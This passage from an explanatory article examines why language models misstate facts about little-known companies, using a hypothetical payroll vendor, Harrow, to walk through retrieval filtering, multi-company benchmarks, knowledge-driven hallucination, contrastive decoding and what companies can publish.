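Removing the company and year from the labels hurt results more than removing the section titles did. A second embedding model gave similar gains. Putting the label in the text means reprocessing the whole collection whenever a label changes, which the separate embedding avoids. The test used only 120 questions, all about famous companies.

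### Requiring a match

Labels make a passage about the right company more likely to appear, but they don't keep the others out. For Harrow's prices, which no page contains, even a perfect ranking would put something irrelevant first. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes what can follow when a search misses the relevant passages: the model gives an incomplete answer, makes something up to fill the gap or declines unnecessarily. It suggests filtering passages by their labels, among other fixes. A builder could apply that to company questions as follows:

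1. Match the name in the question to one legal entity, and ask the user if several fit.
2. Sort the retrieved passages into those about that entity and those about the industry or other companies.
3. Give the model both groups under separate headings, and allow company claims only from the first.
4. If the first group contains nothing on a point, have the product state that it found nothing about the company.

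The fourth step matters most for obscure companies, because an empty result is normal for them. The third step also keeps the buyer's guide, which would be useful as a description of the industry.

Such a filter will sometimes discard good evidence. A page may use Harrow's former name or a product name, and web pages rarely give a company number. The same problem arose in Amin's collection with subsidiaries, which US companies list without identification numbers. Matching by name linked only 246 of about 200,000 subsidiaries to a company that files its own reports. Many of the rest presumably don't file reports, but the matching probably missed some that do. A strict filter prevents some false claims about a company but causes some unnecessary "not found" answers, so a builder has to measure both.

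### Comparing companies and years

Questions about several companies are even harder. *Fin-RATE*, the benchmark on US filings, tested 17 models on 2,500 questions that required one passage, 2,500 that compared companies and 2,500 that tracked one company over several years. In the main test, the models received the correct passages, so search failures could not have caused their errors.

Average accuracy was 28.8% on questions about one passage. It fell by 18.6 percentage points, to 10.1%, on comparisons between companies and by 14.35 points, to 14.4%, on comparisons over time. (The paper's abstract swaps the two drops, but its detailed results support the figures given here.) Human experts scored 92.4%, 82.7% and 85.9% respectively on the three types of question.

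One cause of the drop was that models confused one company with another. In one example, a model credited the water company Cadiz with an improvement in cash that belonged to the other company in the question. But the comparisons also drew on more text and required longer reasoning, so the drop doesn't measure confusion alone. GPT-5 with web search didn't show the drop, scoring between 43% and 44% on all three kinds of question.

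When the models had to rely on retrieved passages instead, accuracy was lower. GPT-5's best result on comparisons between companies was 10.8%, on a smaller sample of questions. In 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search did not find passages for every company. A buyer who asks to compare Harrow with its largest competitor could easily get a documented description of the competitor and a description of the industry under Harrow's name. Searching for each company separately would at least show which one has no passages.

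### When the model has the right text

A model can also receive an accurate description of something unusual and still return the usual version. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with business processes, which resemble industry norms because many companies follow the same steps in the same order.

The study used four processes: taking a sales order, making a booking, handling a complaint and running an internal audit. Each had a standard version in the usual order, a reversed version, and a shuffled version with the same activities in random order. The reversed sales order, for instance, began with sending the customer a confirmation and ended with the customer's first inquiry.

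Ten language models received each version, once as a written description and once as a summary of recorded events. They had to turn each input into a formal diagram, using a supplied list of activity names so that wording would not affect the result. A program then scored from 0 to 1 how closely the order of steps in each diagram matched each version. If a diagram made from a shuffled description matched the standard process best, the model had probably relied on its general knowledge instead of the text.

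The error occurred with every language model Kourani and colleagues tested. They reduced it by adding an instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely fully on the input. Among the 80 diagrams made from reversed or shuffled descriptions, clear cases fell from 27 with the ordinary prompt to 13 with the added instruction. Among the 80 made from event summaries, they fell from 20 to 10.

The next table shows how closely five of the ten models matched, on average, the version described to them in writing, before and after the strict instruction.

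| Language model | Standard | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.25 → 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.53 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.11 → 0.22 |
| Grok 3 Fast | 0.66 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.30 → 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.11 |

The strict instruction helped o3 most clearly. Without it, o3's diagram from the shuffled description of complaint handling matched the standard process at 0.58 and the description at only 0.12. With it, the scores were 0.00 and 0.64. GPT-4.1 nano got worse on shuffled descriptions, falling from 0.18 to 0.11. The instruction could also lower scores on standard descriptions, where Qwen3-235B, which is not in the table, fell from 0.73 to 0.46.

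Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on standard descriptions and one of the worst on shuffled ones. A builder who tested it only on typical companies would have missed the problem, so a test set should include companies that depart from industry practice.

In Harrow's case, a model might read a help page about uploading files by hand and still describe a direct link to accounting software. But a single sentence about file uploads is much easier to follow than a scrambled process with up to 24 activities, and the newer models in Wang and Song's study never chose a remembered label when a short text contradicted it. The strict instruction is easy to try in any retrieval product, but the 2025 results are a reason to test it on the model in use before relying on it.

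### Contrastive decoding

Developers can also change how a model chooses its words. Zhang and colleagues, who formulated the overshadowing law, proposed a method called CoDA that needs no further training. It increases the influence of a part of the question that the rest has drowned out, such as a company's name. The method has three steps:

1. *Masking*: the program hides one part of the question at a time. For Harrow, it would compare "Does Harrow connect to accounting software?" with the same question without the name.
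2. *Comparison*: it calculates the probability of each possible next token for both versions. It considers only plausible tokens, those at least 1% as probable as the most likely one. If the hidden part makes too little difference, the program treats it as overshadowed.
3. *Reweighting*: it lowers the score of tokens that are probable even without the hidden part, and picks the token with the highest new score.

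For a token *y* that is plausible in both versions, the new score is

> score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the name hidden).

The method subtracts a smaller, fixed amount from the scores of tokens that become plausible only when the name is present, so that these tokens aren't at a disadvantage.

Suppose the model did learn from one page that Harrow's customers upload files by hand. With invented probabilities, and each answer treated as a single token, the calculation is:

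| Answer | With "Harrow" | Without it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Manual upload | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |

The ordinary method would choose "direct link" because it has the higher probability, 0.60. CoDA chooses "manual upload" because adding the company's name makes that answer six times as probable.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models with about 7 billion parameters. In MemoTrap, the model had to complete a proverb with an unusual ending given in the instructions. NQ-Swap contained questions where the supplied text conflicted with what the model had learned. The third test used artificial statements that the researchers created. The figures are the percentages of answers that were exactly correct.

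| Test | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Artificial statements | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains are large, but both models still failed more than half the questions in each of these tests. CoDA also worked less well when the frequent pattern was much more common than the rare fact, which is usual for a small company in a well-documented industry. It requires access to the model's probabilities and extra computation for every masked version, so an ordinary chatbot user can't apply it.

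A more basic limit is that CoDA can only bring out facts that the model learned. If no training text mentioned Harrow's file uploads, hiding the name would leave the probabilities almost unchanged. "Direct link" might have a probability of 0.78 with the name and 0.80 without it, and "manual upload" 0.05 in both cases. The new scores would be −0.03 and 0. If the program applied the reweighting anyway, it would choose "manual upload" because of a meaningless difference of two percentage points. That answer happens to be true of Harrow, but the same calculation would give the wrong answer for a vendor that does have a direct link.

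For those cases, developers can train models to decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during training. The size of the reward set the balance between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, where a checker can confirm the answer, so they don't show how a model would treat an industry norm that is right 80% of the time.

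### What companies can publish

Harrow can fill the gap itself by publishing the facts that chatbots get wrong. The most useful ones are those on which it differs from its industry, including things it doesn't offer:

> As of December 2026, Harrow Payroll does not connect directly to accounting software. Customers export a file from Harrow Payroll and upload it by hand.

Some of the research supports this indirectly. Adding a paragraph about the company raised accuracy for all six models that Havaldar and Santus tested, so models can use such text when they have it. The gains from labelled passages also suggest that repeating the company's name and the date near each fact would help, because a search may pick out a passage without the page's heading. But these experiments either supplied the text directly or searched a small, fixed collection, while a search of the open web would have to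 find Harrow's page among thousands of others.

The opinion piece in Entrepreneur recommends that companies publish plain, dated statements of their prices, products and leadership, spell their name the same way everywhere, and have a page that distinguishes them from similarly named businesses. It also recommends getting new coverage in other publications. The writer expects answers that use live search to change within weeks, and answers based on training data to change more slowly. The piece gives no before-and-after results for any of these measures, and the writer's agency sells public relations and link building.

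The article's main figure comes from the search-marketing firm Ahrefs, which found that 79.1% of the lists ChatGPT cited had been updated within the year. That doesn't show that updating a page makes ChatGPT more likely to cite it. If about 79% of all comparable lists had been updated that recently, ChatGPT would be citing recently updated lists at the same rate as the rest. Checking this requires the share among lists that ChatGPT did not cite, which the article doesn't give.

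The better reason for independent coverage is that it gives readers evidence. A reporter who has tried the software can confirm that the upload works as Harrow describes, which Harrow's own page can't do. Independent coverage might also help with models' memory, since the models that Pan and colleagues tested tended to give the version of a fact that appeared in more documents. But ten articles copied from one press release would repeat its claims without verifying them.

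Publishing a feature list has few drawbacks for a company, but publishing prices has more, because competitors will read them and someone has to keep them up to date. A date on the page at least lets readers see when it is old.

Harrow could test whether publishing works by releasing different facts at different times. It might publish its pricing in January and its set-up time in March, and audit chatbots' answers on both topics before and after each date. If the pricing answers improved in February while the set-up answers stayed the same, the new pricing page would be a more likely cause than a general update to the chatbots.
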